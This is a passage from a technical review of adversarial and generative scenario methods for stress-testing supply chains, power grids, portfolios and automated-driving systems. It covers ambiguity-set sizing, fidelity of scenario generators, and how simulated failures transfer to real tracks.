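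Other tests use disruptions that people wrote in advance. *The Collaboration Paradox* (2025) uses four, including a 50% rise in demand for 20 days and the sudden loss of 70% of a manufacturer's stock. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a fire stops a supplier's production for three of the game's 12 periods. In the reported games with a fire, customers still received everything they ordered, but the variance of the supplier's orders reached 179 times that of customer demand. These games showed unstable ordering, but not how much disruption the agents could take before customers went short. An adversary could search for that point by varying the fire's timing and length along with demand.

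### Power outages in Atlanta

In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a flow model on power outages in ten counties around Atlanta. They used 245,472 records, one for every 15 minutes from 2018 to 2024, each giving the outage count for each county. The model learns the ten counts together, so it can reproduce the tendency of neighbouring counties to lose power at the same time.

To check the model, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of pairs of records:

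MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated).

The similarity k is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. If the two distributions are the same, the MMD is zero apart from sampling error. The model's MMD was 0.0150, and the counties' individual distributions and correlations also looked similar to the real ones.

This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary outages, but little evidence that it reproduces storms, which are the reason utilities want such scenarios. A generator that matched 99% of the records perfectly but never produced the worst 1%, about 26 days' worth over the seven years, would have an MMD of at most 0.014, slightly better than the actual model's score.

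Cheng and colleagues also ignore the order of the records, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The model can generate a moment with 50,000 outages but cannot show whether that level lasts an hour or three days, and the duration strongly affects how many repair crews a utility needs. The example has no adversary and no system under test.

A tester could add a transport map, but would have to reconsider the scale, because the model works with the logarithm of one plus the outage count. On that scale, moving a county from 9 outages to 99 would carry the same penalty as moving it from 999 to 9,999.

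### Grids that obey the laws of physics

Scenarios for a grid controller have to satisfy the AC power-flow equations, which link the voltages and power flows in a network to generation and demand. The equations have no solution for some combinations of network and demand.

Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution*, trained a diffusion model to generate whole grids. It produces the network first, then the electrical properties of the lines, then the demand over time. During training, a simulator checks the generated grids and gives each one a reward:

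R = ½ × (1 if the equations have a solution, otherwise 0) + ½ × e^(−τ × violations).

The violations are the total amount by which voltages, line flows and generators exceed their limits, and τ sets how quickly the reward falls. The feasibility score in the table is the exponential alone. The last column gives the share of single-line losses after which the simulator still finds a solution. A bus is a node of the grid.

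| Grid and generator | Solution found | Feasibility score | Line losses survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, full method | 98.6% | 0.934 | 76.8% |
| 14 buses, no reward | 86.5% | 0.812 | 54.7% |
| 14 buses, random changes to a known grid | 88.5% | 0.662 | 48.9% |
| 118 buses, full method | 92.8% | 0.876 | 68.5% |

The reward clearly helps, and statistical resemblance to the reference grids is a poor substitute for it. In a comparison on a 36-bus grid, one older method matched the reference grids' pattern of connections almost perfectly, but its feasibility score was only 0.238, compared with 0.912 for the new method.

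The drawback of this reward for stress testing is that it combines physical laws, which no real grid can break, with operating limits, which real grids exceed when something goes wrong. The generator therefore learns to avoid overloaded lines and low voltages, which are among the failures a tester wants to find. It also favors feasible grids but does not guarantee them, so an adversary could seek out the 7% of 118-bus scenarios that have no solution. Xiao and colleagues' stress test multiplies all demand by the same factor and includes no adversary or controller.

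Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, keeps the laws and the limits apart. The system under test is a neural network that predicts the solution of the power-flow equations on a 14-bus grid. Parker starts from an ordinary operating point x₀ and looks for the smallest change that makes the prediction dangerously wrong:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖₁, subject to predicted voltage ≥ 0.94 and true voltage ≤ 0.90.

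The voltages are fractions of the nominal value, and 0.94 is the lower operating limit. The true voltage comes from the power-flow equations, which the search treats as a hard constraint, so every error it finds is at a physically possible point. The search problem resembles the transport map's problem for a single scenario, except that Parker fixes the failure and minimises the distance.

The search found a failure in 64 of 90 attempts, and the successful attempts took 14 seconds on average. Most of the failures required changing only one or two inputs. In one case, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough. The 26 unsuccessful attempts do not show that the network is reliable in those cases, because the solver searches only locally. A controller that relied on this network could overlook a low voltage, but Parker tested only the network's predictions.

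### Grid controllers under attack

Researchers have tested grid controllers in closed loop for several years, largely through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). A controller runs a simulated grid by rerouting power and adjusting generators, and in many versions an opponent disconnects lines.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controller that completed 189 of 208 week-long tests on a 118-bus grid. In these tests, an opponent attacks lines at random times and prefers heavily loaded ones, so the most loaded line is four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded. But the opponent cancels an attack if any of its possible targets in the same region is already out of service.

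The controller takes advantage of this rule by keeping one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. Across 764 practice scenarios, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this and warn that an attacker free to choose any line could exploit the disconnected lines. They recommend adversaries that adapt their timing and targets.

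A controller can score well against a fixed opponent by learning the opponent's rules, which is a good reason to optimise the adversary against the controller instead. Making a fixed opponent more aggressive doesn't solve the problem. The opponent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) targets heavily loaded lines at every step, but it still follows a rule that a controller could learn.

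*Data Poisoning* (2024) describes how Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against winning L2RPN controllers. The adversary learned which line disconnections did the most damage, and the winning controller became more resilient after training against it. This work is closer to Dai and colleagues' proposal than any of the flow-model examples in these sectors, although the adversary disconnects lines instead of transporting a distribution. A smooth transport map is better suited to changes in demand, wind and sunshine than to disconnected lines.

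Stronger adversaries can also cause failures that no controller could prevent, like a crash that no driver could avoid. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, found that controllers struggled against the current opponents and suggested trying a more balanced one. Some sequences of line losses would black out a grid whatever the controller did, so a tester should check whether any sequence of actions could have prevented the blackout.

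### A portfolio with an adversary

The other worked example in the 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues does include an adversary. They divide money among six funds, one each for large US companies, small US companies, companies in other developed countries, emerging markets, bonds and gold. They train a flow model on daily returns from 2023 and 2024. Particle gradient descent–ascent then adjusts the portfolio while an adversary makes the returns worse.

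They trained portfolios with γ = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and one without an adversary, and compared their growth in 2025. The portfolio with γ = 0.1 did best, both in this comparison and in a stress test that lowered every fund's daily return by 0.1 percentage points.

The stress test adds almost no evidence because it affects every portfolio almost equally. A portfolio's weights sum to 1, so its daily return falls by 0.1 percentage points whichever funds it holds. Over 250 trading days, every portfolio ends up about 22% lower, and their ranking hardly changes. Cheng and colleagues describe the test as deliberately simple. A test in which shares fell but bonds did not would have been more informative.

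It is also possible to work out roughly what the adversary does here. The target return is 2% per day, which funds like these rarely reach, so nearly every day counts as a shortfall and the loss is almost a straight line. If w is the vector of portfolio weights, the adversary's best move is close to

T(x) = x − γw,

which lowers each fund's return in proportion to the money in it. After the transport penalty, this raises the loss by γ‖w‖²/2. The sum of squared weights, ‖w‖², is 1 if all the money is in one fund and 1/6 if the money is spread equally. In effect, the adversary adds a penalty for concentration, and a larger γ pushes the portfolio towards equal weights.

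Spreading money more evenly may well be sensible, but an investor could add this penalty directly, without a generative model. The choice of γ = 0.1 also rests on a single year of returns, and another year could favour a different value. Each portfolio has fixed target weights, so the example doesn't test a trading system that reacts to the market.

### Stretching recorded losses

A financial dataset may not contain losses as large as a tester wants to study. Deo creates such losses by stretching the recorded data, without using an adversary. The method relies on large-deviations theory, which describes the most likely ways for a rare event to happen.

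Suppose the loss is the sum of two independent risk factors, and each exceeds t with probability e^(−t^α). A loss of 20 could come from two factors of 10 or from one factor of 20. With α = 1.2, both factors are about 110 times as likely to exceed 10 as the first is to exceed 20, so a plausible stress scenario is a combined shock. With α = 0.9, the first factor exceeding 20 is about three times as likely as both exceeding 10, so a plausible scenario is a single large shock.

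Deo's map keeps these preferences while making the values more extreme. It multiplies each factor xⱼ by s^κⱼ, where s is greater than 1 and

κⱼ = log(1 + xⱼ) / log(1 + the largest factor).

With s = 2, the record (9, 9) becomes (18, 18), and (9, 2) becomes (18, 2.8). The largest factor doubles and smaller ones grow by less. Deo proves that, for very large losses, this stretching makes every combination less rare in the same way, so the most likely causes remain the most likely. A loss with probability p appears in the stretched data with probability of roughly p^(1/s^α). If α = 1.2 and s = 2, a loss that occurs once in 1,000 records appears about once in 20.

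The tester stretches every record, calculates its loss and keeps the records above the chosen threshold. This takes one loss calculation per record and no gradients. Deo chooses the smallest s that leaves about 50 records.

Deo tested the method on two simulated financial networks, stretching 250 to 1,000 records. In the first network, 30 insurers share the losses from 10 insured objects. At a threshold that only one loss in 1,000 exceeds, the stretched records came close to the true distribution of severe losses. A Gaussian copula, a common model that links the factors through their correlations, produced no losses above the threshold in 100,000 draws.

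The second network has 30 banks that owe one another money, and 20 risk factors drive their losses. Deo arranged the banks in three ways: around one hub, around a core group, or with links between all of them. In all three, stretching was more accurate at a one-in-100 threshold than the copula or reusing the recorded severe losses. Deo also checked the one-in-1,000 threshold for the insurers and the fully linked banks, and the method gave roughly the right share of institutions in distress and the right concentration of losses among them.

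The results are encouraging for so few records, but Deo simulated all the data from distributions that suit the theory. The theory does not cover factors with power-law tails, which are often used to describe large market movements. The Gaussian copula is also a weak baseline because it tends to underestimate how often extreme values occur together. Deo did not compare the method with a flow model.

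The theory also assumes that very large losses grow roughly in proportion to the factors behind them. This assumption is reasonable for an insurer with fixed commitments, but it would fail for an automated trading system that sells everything after a set loss, because the system's behaviour changes at the point where the stretched records go beyond the data.

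## How faithful must the scenario generator be to the real process?

Deo's method depends on an assumption about the tails of the data that a tester with a few hundred records can hardly check. Dai and colleagues suggest that testers often don't need this kind of accuracy. When data are scarce, they write, "the generator need only represent the ambiguity set with structure and control", and "fidelity to the true process is secondary". They reason that such a generator is used to find failures that damage the particular system under test, so it doesn't have to reproduce the world.

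Dai and colleagues don't define structure and control at this point. The rest of their article suggests that structure means physical rules such as capacity limits, and that control means the tester decides how far the adversary can go. Their claim is also limited, because a generator that represents an ambiguity set is useful only if the set is sensible. They ask which kinds of stress are credible and how much probability to allow for errors in the model. Answering these questions requires some knowledge of the true process P*, so some of the need for fidelity shifts from the generator to the ambiguity set.

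They offer no experiment or proof for the claim, and whether it holds depends on the aim of the test.

### Finding a failure

If a tester draws scenarios independently from Q, the first failure takes 1/Q(F) runs on average, regardless of the true density. In the example with a standard normal P and failure at x ≥ 3, half the scenarios fail under the transport map with γ = 3, so the search takes two runs on average. If P is wrong and the true process has a mean of 0.5 or a standard deviation of 1.5, the search still takes two runs on average and finds the same failure region.

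For falsification, the claim is largely right, provided the failures could really happen. If S is the set of scenarios that can occur, finding the first usable failure takes 1/Q(F ∩ S) runs on average. Suppose half the scenarios fail but only one failure in 50 is physically possible. The search then takes 100 runs instead of two, and someone has to examine and reject about 49 impossible failures.

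The opposite mistake, using a generator that cannot produce some kind of failure, is harder to notice. Such a generator will never find that failure, however long it runs. The formally verified controller for the car on a hill illustrates the risk, since its failures lay just outside the conditions in the proof. Scarce data make such gaps likely. If 1% of cyclists cross the junction from the wrong direction, there is a 37% chance that 100 recordings include none of them. A generator trained on those recordings may never produce a wrong-way cyclist, and a transport map that can only move scenarios a short distance may not either.

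Falsification therefore needs a generator that is right about which events can happen, and which can happen together, but not about how often they happen. Some of this knowledge can come from physics or from data collected elsewhere. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a pretrained generator and adapting it with limited data from the field. Training data from many junctions probably includes wrong-way cyclists, even if the recordings from the junction under study contain none.

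### Estimating how often failures occur

The same errors in P that made no difference to the search have a large effect on the failure rate. The table gives the true failure rates for two thresholds when the tester's model is a standard normal distribution.

| True process | Rate of x ≥ 3 | Compared with the model | Rate of x ≥ 5 | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model | 0.00135 | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
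| Mean 0.5 | 0.0062 | 4.6 times | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 times |
| Standard deviation 1.5 | 0.023 | 17 times | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 times |

The rarer the failure, the more a given error in P matters. Importance weights don't correct this error, because they account only for the difference between Q and P. A better estimator gives a more precise estimate of the failure probability under P, but it doesn't reduce the error from using P instead of P*.

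Errors of this kind are easy to make with little data. A mean estimated from 20 recordings is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, the true rate of x ≥ 3 is twice the estimate. A standard deviation estimated from the same recordings is typically off by about 16%, and an underestimate of that size can make the true rate 3.6 times the estimate.

A generator can fit the real process well overall and still badly misjudge how often extreme scenarios occur. Suppose 99% of real scenarios come from a standard normal distribution and 1% from a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3. About two thirds of the scenarios from the wider distribution fall between −3 and 3, where they look ordinary. But the wider distribution makes x ≥ 3 roughly twice as common, and x ≥ 5 about 1,700 times as common, as under the standard normal alone.

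### Two models of the same traffic

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, used real traffic data and found that two reasonable models can disagree about the collision rate by a factor of 40. The data were 2,916 cut-ins, where a car moves into the lane just ahead of another, taken from drone recordings of German motorways. Four numbers describe each cut-in: the speeds of the two cars, the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and the gap between them.

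They fitted two models of P to these numbers, a normalizing flow and a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small bell curve on every recorded cut-in and averages the curves. The system under test was a driver model that brakes gently at the first sign of risk and harder as the danger grows. They repeated everything 50 times for each amount of data, starting with 10% of the cut-ins.

The fits were compared by how much density each model gave to cut-ins not used to fit it. The flow did clearly better with more than 30% of the data. For the most extreme cut-ins, though, the kernel estimate did better with up to 40% of the data, and the two were about equal above that. The collision probability was on average roughly 40 times higher with the kernel estimate than with the flow.

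As de Gelder and colleagues acknowledge, there is no true collision rate to compare the estimates with. The kernel estimate is probably too high, since its bell curves widen the distribution. If the data are standard normal and each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 1.12. This makes x ≥ 3 look 2.7 times as common as it is, and x ≥ 5 look about 13 times as common. The curves tend to be wider when there are fewer recordings, and the estimated collision probability did fall as the researchers added data. But the flow may also give too little probability to the tails. The equal scores on extreme cut-ins don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because that group includes harmless cases such as a fast car that pulls in far ahead.

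The flow's estimate also depended on its random starting weights, so it varied between repetitions even with all the data, while the kernel estimate barely changed.

De Gelder and colleagues used a kernel estimate to build Q for the importance sampling in both cases. They explain that a Q with heavy tails may converge more slowly, whereas one with light tails can miss collisions altogether. The kernel model's extra width therefore makes it a safer choice for the search, even though it probably makes the model a poor estimate of P.

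### Putting a bound on the real risk

A tester who cannot estimate the risk may still be able to bound it. If the true process P* belongs to the ambiguity set B, then

E[ℓ(θ, x)] under P* ≤ max over Q in B of E[ℓ(θ, x)] under Q,

because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any member. This is the best argument for the claim that fidelity is secondary. P can be quite wrong, as long as the set around it is large enough to include the truth.

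For two normal distributions of one variable, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in their means plus the squared difference in their standard deviations. Both alternatives in the earlier table are therefore exactly 0.5 away from the model, although one's failure rate at x ≥ 3 is nearly four times the other's. Blanchet and Murthy's result on enlarged failure regions gives the worst-case failure rate for each radius δ.

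| Radius δ | Worst-case rate of x ≥ 3 | Valid if the true mean is 0.5 (rate 0.62%) | Valid if the true standard deviation is 1.5 (rate 2.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | Yes | No |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 28% | Yes | Yes |

At δ = 0.25 the bound holds in both cases even though neither true process is in the set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) makes the more general point that the guarantee can hold at radii too small to contain P*. Whether it does depends on the loss. If the loss is x itself, the bound at δ = 0.25 is 0.25, and a true process with a mean of 0.5 exceeds it. A radius of 0.5 is safe for every loss but gives a failure rate 5 to 20 times too high.

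The bound also requires the global maximum, and a gradient search that stops at a local maximum may underestimate the real risk.

Many of the methods described earlier fix the penalty parameter γ instead of δ, so they have no explicit ambiguity set. A similar argument still works. The penalised maximum is at least as large as the value for Q = P*, and therefore

E[ℓ] under P* ≤ (penalised maximum) + W₂(P, P*)²/(2γ).

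For the loss x and γ = 0.5, the penalised maximum is 0.25. If the true mean is 0.5, the distance term adds 0.25, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the true mean. This version of the bound holds for every P*, but to use it the tester needs some idea of how far away P* is.

If the loss changes gradually, the tester can get a bound without any search. Suppose the loss never changes by more than L when a scenario moves by one unit, a property called *Lipschitz continuity*. Then

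|E[ℓ] under P* − E[ℓ] under P| ≤ L · W₂(P, P*).

This follows from pairing each scenario from P with one from P* according to the optimal transport plan. The losses in a pair differ by at most L times the distance between the two scenarios, and the average distance is at most W₂. If each extra km/h brings the cyclist 4 cm closer to the car and the modelled speeds are 3 km/h from the true ones, the average gap is off by at most 12 cm.

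This bound is almost useless for rare failures, because a crash-or-no-crash loss jumps at the threshold and has no finite L. A tester could replace that loss with a ramp that rises from 0 at x = 2 to 1 at x = 3 and never lies below the crash loss. With a distance of 0.5, the bound on the failure rate is 51%, although the true rate is 0.62% or 2.3%. A moderately wrong P can be good enough for estimating the average gap but useless for estimating the collision rate.

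### Deciding what to repair first

A search may find more failures than engineers have time to repair. Sinha and colleagues note that in open environments such as city streets, it is trivial to show that failures exist. They agree with researchers who think it is more important to know how often failures occur overall and how likely each kind is relative to the others. In their rocket test, for example, gusts at high and medium altitude dominated the failures, and engineers would need to know how often each occurs to decide which to prepare for first.

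Choosing which failures to repair first requires a less faithful model than estimating p, because only the ratios between failure probabilities matter. An error that makes every failure look ten times too rare leaves the order of repairs unchanged. But errors rarely affect all failures equally. Suppose one kind of failure occurs when x₁ ≥ 3 and another when x₂ ≥ 3.5, and the model treats both variables as standard normal. The first kind then looks about six times as common as the second. If the true standard deviation of x₂ is 1.5, the second kind is about seven times as common as the first, and the engineers will repair the less common kind first.

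A failure's severity matters as well as its frequency, so a rare collision at 60 km/h may deserve attention before a common scrape in a car park. Engineers can often judge severity from the simulation alone, but they need a reasonable P to judge frequency.

### The case for realism

Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between P and the real environment could make people overconfident in the system under test. Their method can only find failures within the modelled conditions. They want regulators and industry to do more to standardise the operating conditions for each task. They also recommend software that detects unusual conditions in service, as well as distributionally robust optimisation. Dai and colleagues favour the latter, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. Sinha and colleagues worry that people will take a low failure rate at face value, but a worst-case test is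 not meant to measure that rate.

In traffic research, Gong and colleagues raise a different objection, that scenes built by adversarial search may not reflect the statistics of real driving. They want scenes for training and comparing driving systems as well as for finding faults, and training and comparison depend on how often events occur in real traffic. A planner trained on drivers who swerve into it on purpose may learn to brake unnecessarily.

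Yet some of their own evidence suggests that when real dangerous scenes are scarce, adding cruder examples can make a generator more realistic. Adding scripted simulations to the few real dangerous scenes in the training data led the generator to produce more near misses and brought its output closer to real dangerous scenes. The displacement error on real dangerous scenes held out from training was 7.2 when 40% of the dangerous training examples were real, 8.3 when all were real and 8.0 when all were simulated. With about 100 test scenes, some of this difference may be due to chance.

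The 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim. It recommends simpler methods, such as kernel density estimates or resampling the records, when data are limited or there are few variables, and describes generative models as most useful when training samples are abundant. Yao Xie co-wrote both the tutorial and the article with the fidelity claim. The two positions are compatible if the tester uses a simple model for P and a flow only for the adversary's map. Dai and colleagues allow this and add that even the map can be simple when there are few variables.

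The tutorial's advice on evaluation is probably the most useful way to settle such disputes. Cheng and colleagues judge a generator by its *decision regret*, the extra loss from making a decision with the generated distribution instead of the true one. Their example is a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Suppose each missing item costs the shop 9 and each unsold item costs 1. The shop should then order enough to meet demand 90% of the time. If the model's demand distribution has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the shop orders 113. If the true mean is 105, it should have ordered 118, and its expected cost is 20.2 instead of 17.6. An error of half a standard deviation thus raises the cost by 15%, whereas with the same error, failures at x ≥ 3 were 4.6 times as frequent as the model predicted.

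Regret is rarely observable, because nobody knows the true distribution. Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating it from later periods not used to train the model, or from stress scenarios common to all the methods being compared.

### How large should the ambiguity set be?

The set has to allow for error from having few recordings and error from changes between recording and use. Since Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, the distance from P to P* is at most the sum of these two errors. More past data reduces only the first error.

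Statistical theory covers the first kind. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) derives a radius for which a set centred on the recordings gives a guarantee with a chosen confidence. This radius shrinks slowly as recordings are added. By the formula in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, halving it takes 2ᵐ times as much data when a scenario has m numbers and the distance is plain rather than squared. For the motorway cut-ins, with four numbers each, halving it would take about 47,000 recordings instead of 2,916. With ten numbers, it takes 1,024 times as much data. No better formula can avoid this if the set has to contain P*.

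A set can be much smaller if it has to give a valid bound for only one loss. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* describes its theoretical radius as too conservative in practice and recommends bootstrapping or cross-validation. In a stress test, the tester could repeatedly split the recordings at random, build P from one part each time, and choose the smallest δ for which the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss in the other part in, say, 95% of the splits. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) describes later theoretical rules that also avoid the poor scaling with dimension, but notes that if the radius is too small, the method behaves like ordinary averaging and loses its purpose. *Distributionally Robust Bootstrap Optimization* (2021) treats the radius as a setting that balances performance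 against the risk of breaking a constraint.

Several methods from 2026 try to learn the radius:

- *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a high quantile of past forecast errors. For the 90% quantile, the training penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which an error exceeds the radius and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The best radius is then one that covers 90% of the errors. A further term discourages large sets.
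- *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) starts from a class of distributions that might be the true one. It draws candidates from this class, works out the radius that each would need for a given confidence, and takes the largest.
- *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) first corrects the predictive model with a learned map. The radius then has to cover only the remaining error of the correction and the error from using a limited number of scenarios.

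In the experiments of *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), learned radii could make the ambiguity sets considerably more reliable but did not consistently improve the resulting decisions.

These methods learn from data that resemble the period of use, so they can easily miss a change in the process itself. To account for such changes, Dai and colleagues recommend calibrating the set on historical periods of stress, but don't work out how. A simple way is to measure how far the process moved in an earlier crisis. Suppose daily demand at a warehouse normally has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and in a past crisis these rose to 120 and 15. If demand is roughly normally distributed, the distance is √(20² + 5²) = 20.6, which the tester can use as δ. Two ordinary months differ by about 3 on this measure by chance alone, so a distance of 3 or 4 would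 not be evidence of stress.

There are seldom enough crises to do this well. Even if the next crisis comes from the same distribution as the last nine, there is a one in ten chance that it will be further from normal than any of them. A crisis in demand also doesn't show how late deliveries could become.

A very large δ also causes problems, because almost every system fails and the test cannot distinguish good systems from bad ones. A designer who uses the same set may produce a car that drives very slowly through every junction. Reporting results for several values of δ is therefore better than relying on one.

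### A protocol in six steps

Dai and colleagues combine these choices in a protocol for robust design. The examples here refer to their factory and distribution centre.

1. Define the invariants and the loss. Invariants are rules that must always hold, such as nonnegative demand and the balance of goods.
2. Identify plausible kinds of shift, for instance higher demand, slower deliveries or both at once.
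3. Choose the type of ambiguity set. It can use the Wasserstein distance, a divergence or moments, or it can set separate limits for separate events, such as a strike.
4. Calibrate its size on historical periods of stress.
5. Tune the balance between caution and performance.
6. Link alarms in service to breaches of the worst-case bound.

They also recommend reporting results under P alongside those under the worst case, so that managers and regulators can see how cautious the design is.

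Steps 2 and 4 depend on real evidence about the process, so fidelity can't be entirely secondary even in this scheme. Step 5 is for designers who can still change the system. A tester with a fixed system can only report how the worst-case loss grows with δ.

The sixth step partly makes up for a poor choice of set. Suppose the worst-case probability of a backlog is 5% per period, and the distribution centre has backlogs in 4 of its first 20 periods. If periods were independent, the probability of this would be at most 1.6%, so the true process probably lies outside the set. (Backlogs carry over from one period to the next, so a careful tester would count separate episodes.) Dai and colleagues would then switch to a conservative stocking rule and, if the breaches continued, require human approval. For vehicles, they suggest watching earlier signs, such as the rate of near misses, rather than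 waiting for collisions.

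## What do a found failure and a clean run prove about the real system?

Alarms like these help only once the system is in service. Before that, the tester has to judge it mainly from simulated runs. A search either finds a scenario in which the system fails or ends in a clean run, meaning the budget runs out without a failure.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. These differences can mislead testers in two ways. A *false alarm* is a failure that happens in simulation but not in reality, so engineers waste time on it. *False confidence* arises when the simulator is easier than reality and the system passes tests that it would fail on the road.

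There is little evidence on how often either error occurs. Only 34 of the studies measure a safety outcome such as the collision rate, and only 8 report pass/fail rates or how often the automation had to hand over control. Many of the others compare images, sensor readings or the car's path. Test results are hard to infer from these comparisons because a more realistic image may not affect the result, while a small delay can determine whether a car brakes in time.

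### Taking simulated failures to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took failures found in simulation and repeated them with a full-size car running Baidu's Apollo. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. Three parameters set when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they wait. The researchers drew 1,294 scenarios at random and ran them in a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, which counted as unsafe.

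They then chose seven scenarios and ran each several times on the real track, with a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures were a useful guide to real ones, although with only eight runs the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Repeated runs of the same scenario differed a lot. In one scenario, the closest distance was 4.8 m in simulation and ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m on the track. Some of this variation probably arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. Both scenarios that failed in simulation had at least one safe run on the track, so a single safe run does not prove that a simulated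 failure was a false alarm.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed the recorded data to find out what had gone wrong. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Engineers can work on faults like these even if the simulated and real runs differ in detail. But eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, so a tester can confirm only a small sample of the failures a search produces.

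A more recent track test, reported in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), is harder to interpret. Researchers rebuilt two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times. In 11 runs of one scenario, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction, and in 9 runs of the other, it did not steer clear of an accelerating scooter. These failures are serious because the researchers had made both scenarios easier to keep the test safe, for example by limiting the vehicle's speed. But two scenarios are too few to estimate what share of the generated failures would also occur in a real vehicle.

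### Optimised failures may transfer less well

Fremont and colleagues found their failures by random sampling. An adversary that maximises the simulated loss will probably produce more false alarms, because it moves towards any high-loss scenario, whether the cause is a fault in the system or an error in the simulator.

Suppose the true loss in ordinary scenarios is standard normal, the simulator adds an independent error with the same distribution, and the system fails when the true loss reaches 3. Among scenarios with a simulated loss of 4, the average true loss is 2, and 8% are real failures. If the error's standard deviation is halved, 67% are real failures.

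*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) provides some evidence of this effect. The study tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera images, first in simulation and then on a 1:16-scale car on a real track. In most tests, the researchers degraded the images in ordinary ways, such as blur or poor light. In the others, they added a pattern optimised to mislead the network.

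| Change to the images | Tests | Failures in simulation | Failures on the track | Worse in simulation | Worse on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary degradation | 285 | 197 | 206 | 15% | 27% |
| Optimised pattern | 36 | 32 | 22 | 44% | 0% |

Stocco and colleagues think the optimised patterns did less harm on the track because real images vary more and contain noise. One of the networks failed 8 of its 12 pattern tests in simulation and none on the track. A transport map that changes a cyclist's path doesn't rely on exact pixel values, so the failures it finds may carry over better than the pattern failures did. They could still depend on other simulator errors, such as a simulated car that brakes too slowly.

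### Which part of the simulation is wrong?

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco replaced parts of a simulation with real equipment to see which part caused the wrong results. They used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, and two driving programs. One program steers directly from camera images, and the other locates obstacles with the depth sensor and then plans a path.

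Besides full simulation and fully real tests, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car moved but its program received simulated sensor data. In the other, the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Test | Fully real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real sensors, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
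| Camera program, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor program, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera program, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

With the same obstacles at the same bend, the simulator gave false alarms for one program and false confidence for the other. Testers therefore have to judge its accuracy separately for each system. Real sensor data corrected the results in all three rows, whereas a real car with simulated sensors did not.

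In a further test, the researchers gave the depth-sensor program the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs, both in simulation and in reality, so its real failures had come from perception. The simulated car's left-turn radius was also 45% too small, but this caused no failures in that test. Most of the flow-based driving tests described earlier also give the planner exact positions, so their clean runs don't rule out perception failures.

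Testing perception on real recordings is cheaper than testing it on a track. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated failure as a program and search a labelled dataset for real scenes that match it. The tester can then see whether the failure also occurs on real sensor data. But a recording does not change in response to what the car does, and a rare scenario may have no match in the dataset.

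The software tested in simulation can also differ from the software on the vehicle. A participant in the study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which examined testing at several companies, noted that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. A simulated test of the original network could miss failures that the conversion introduces.

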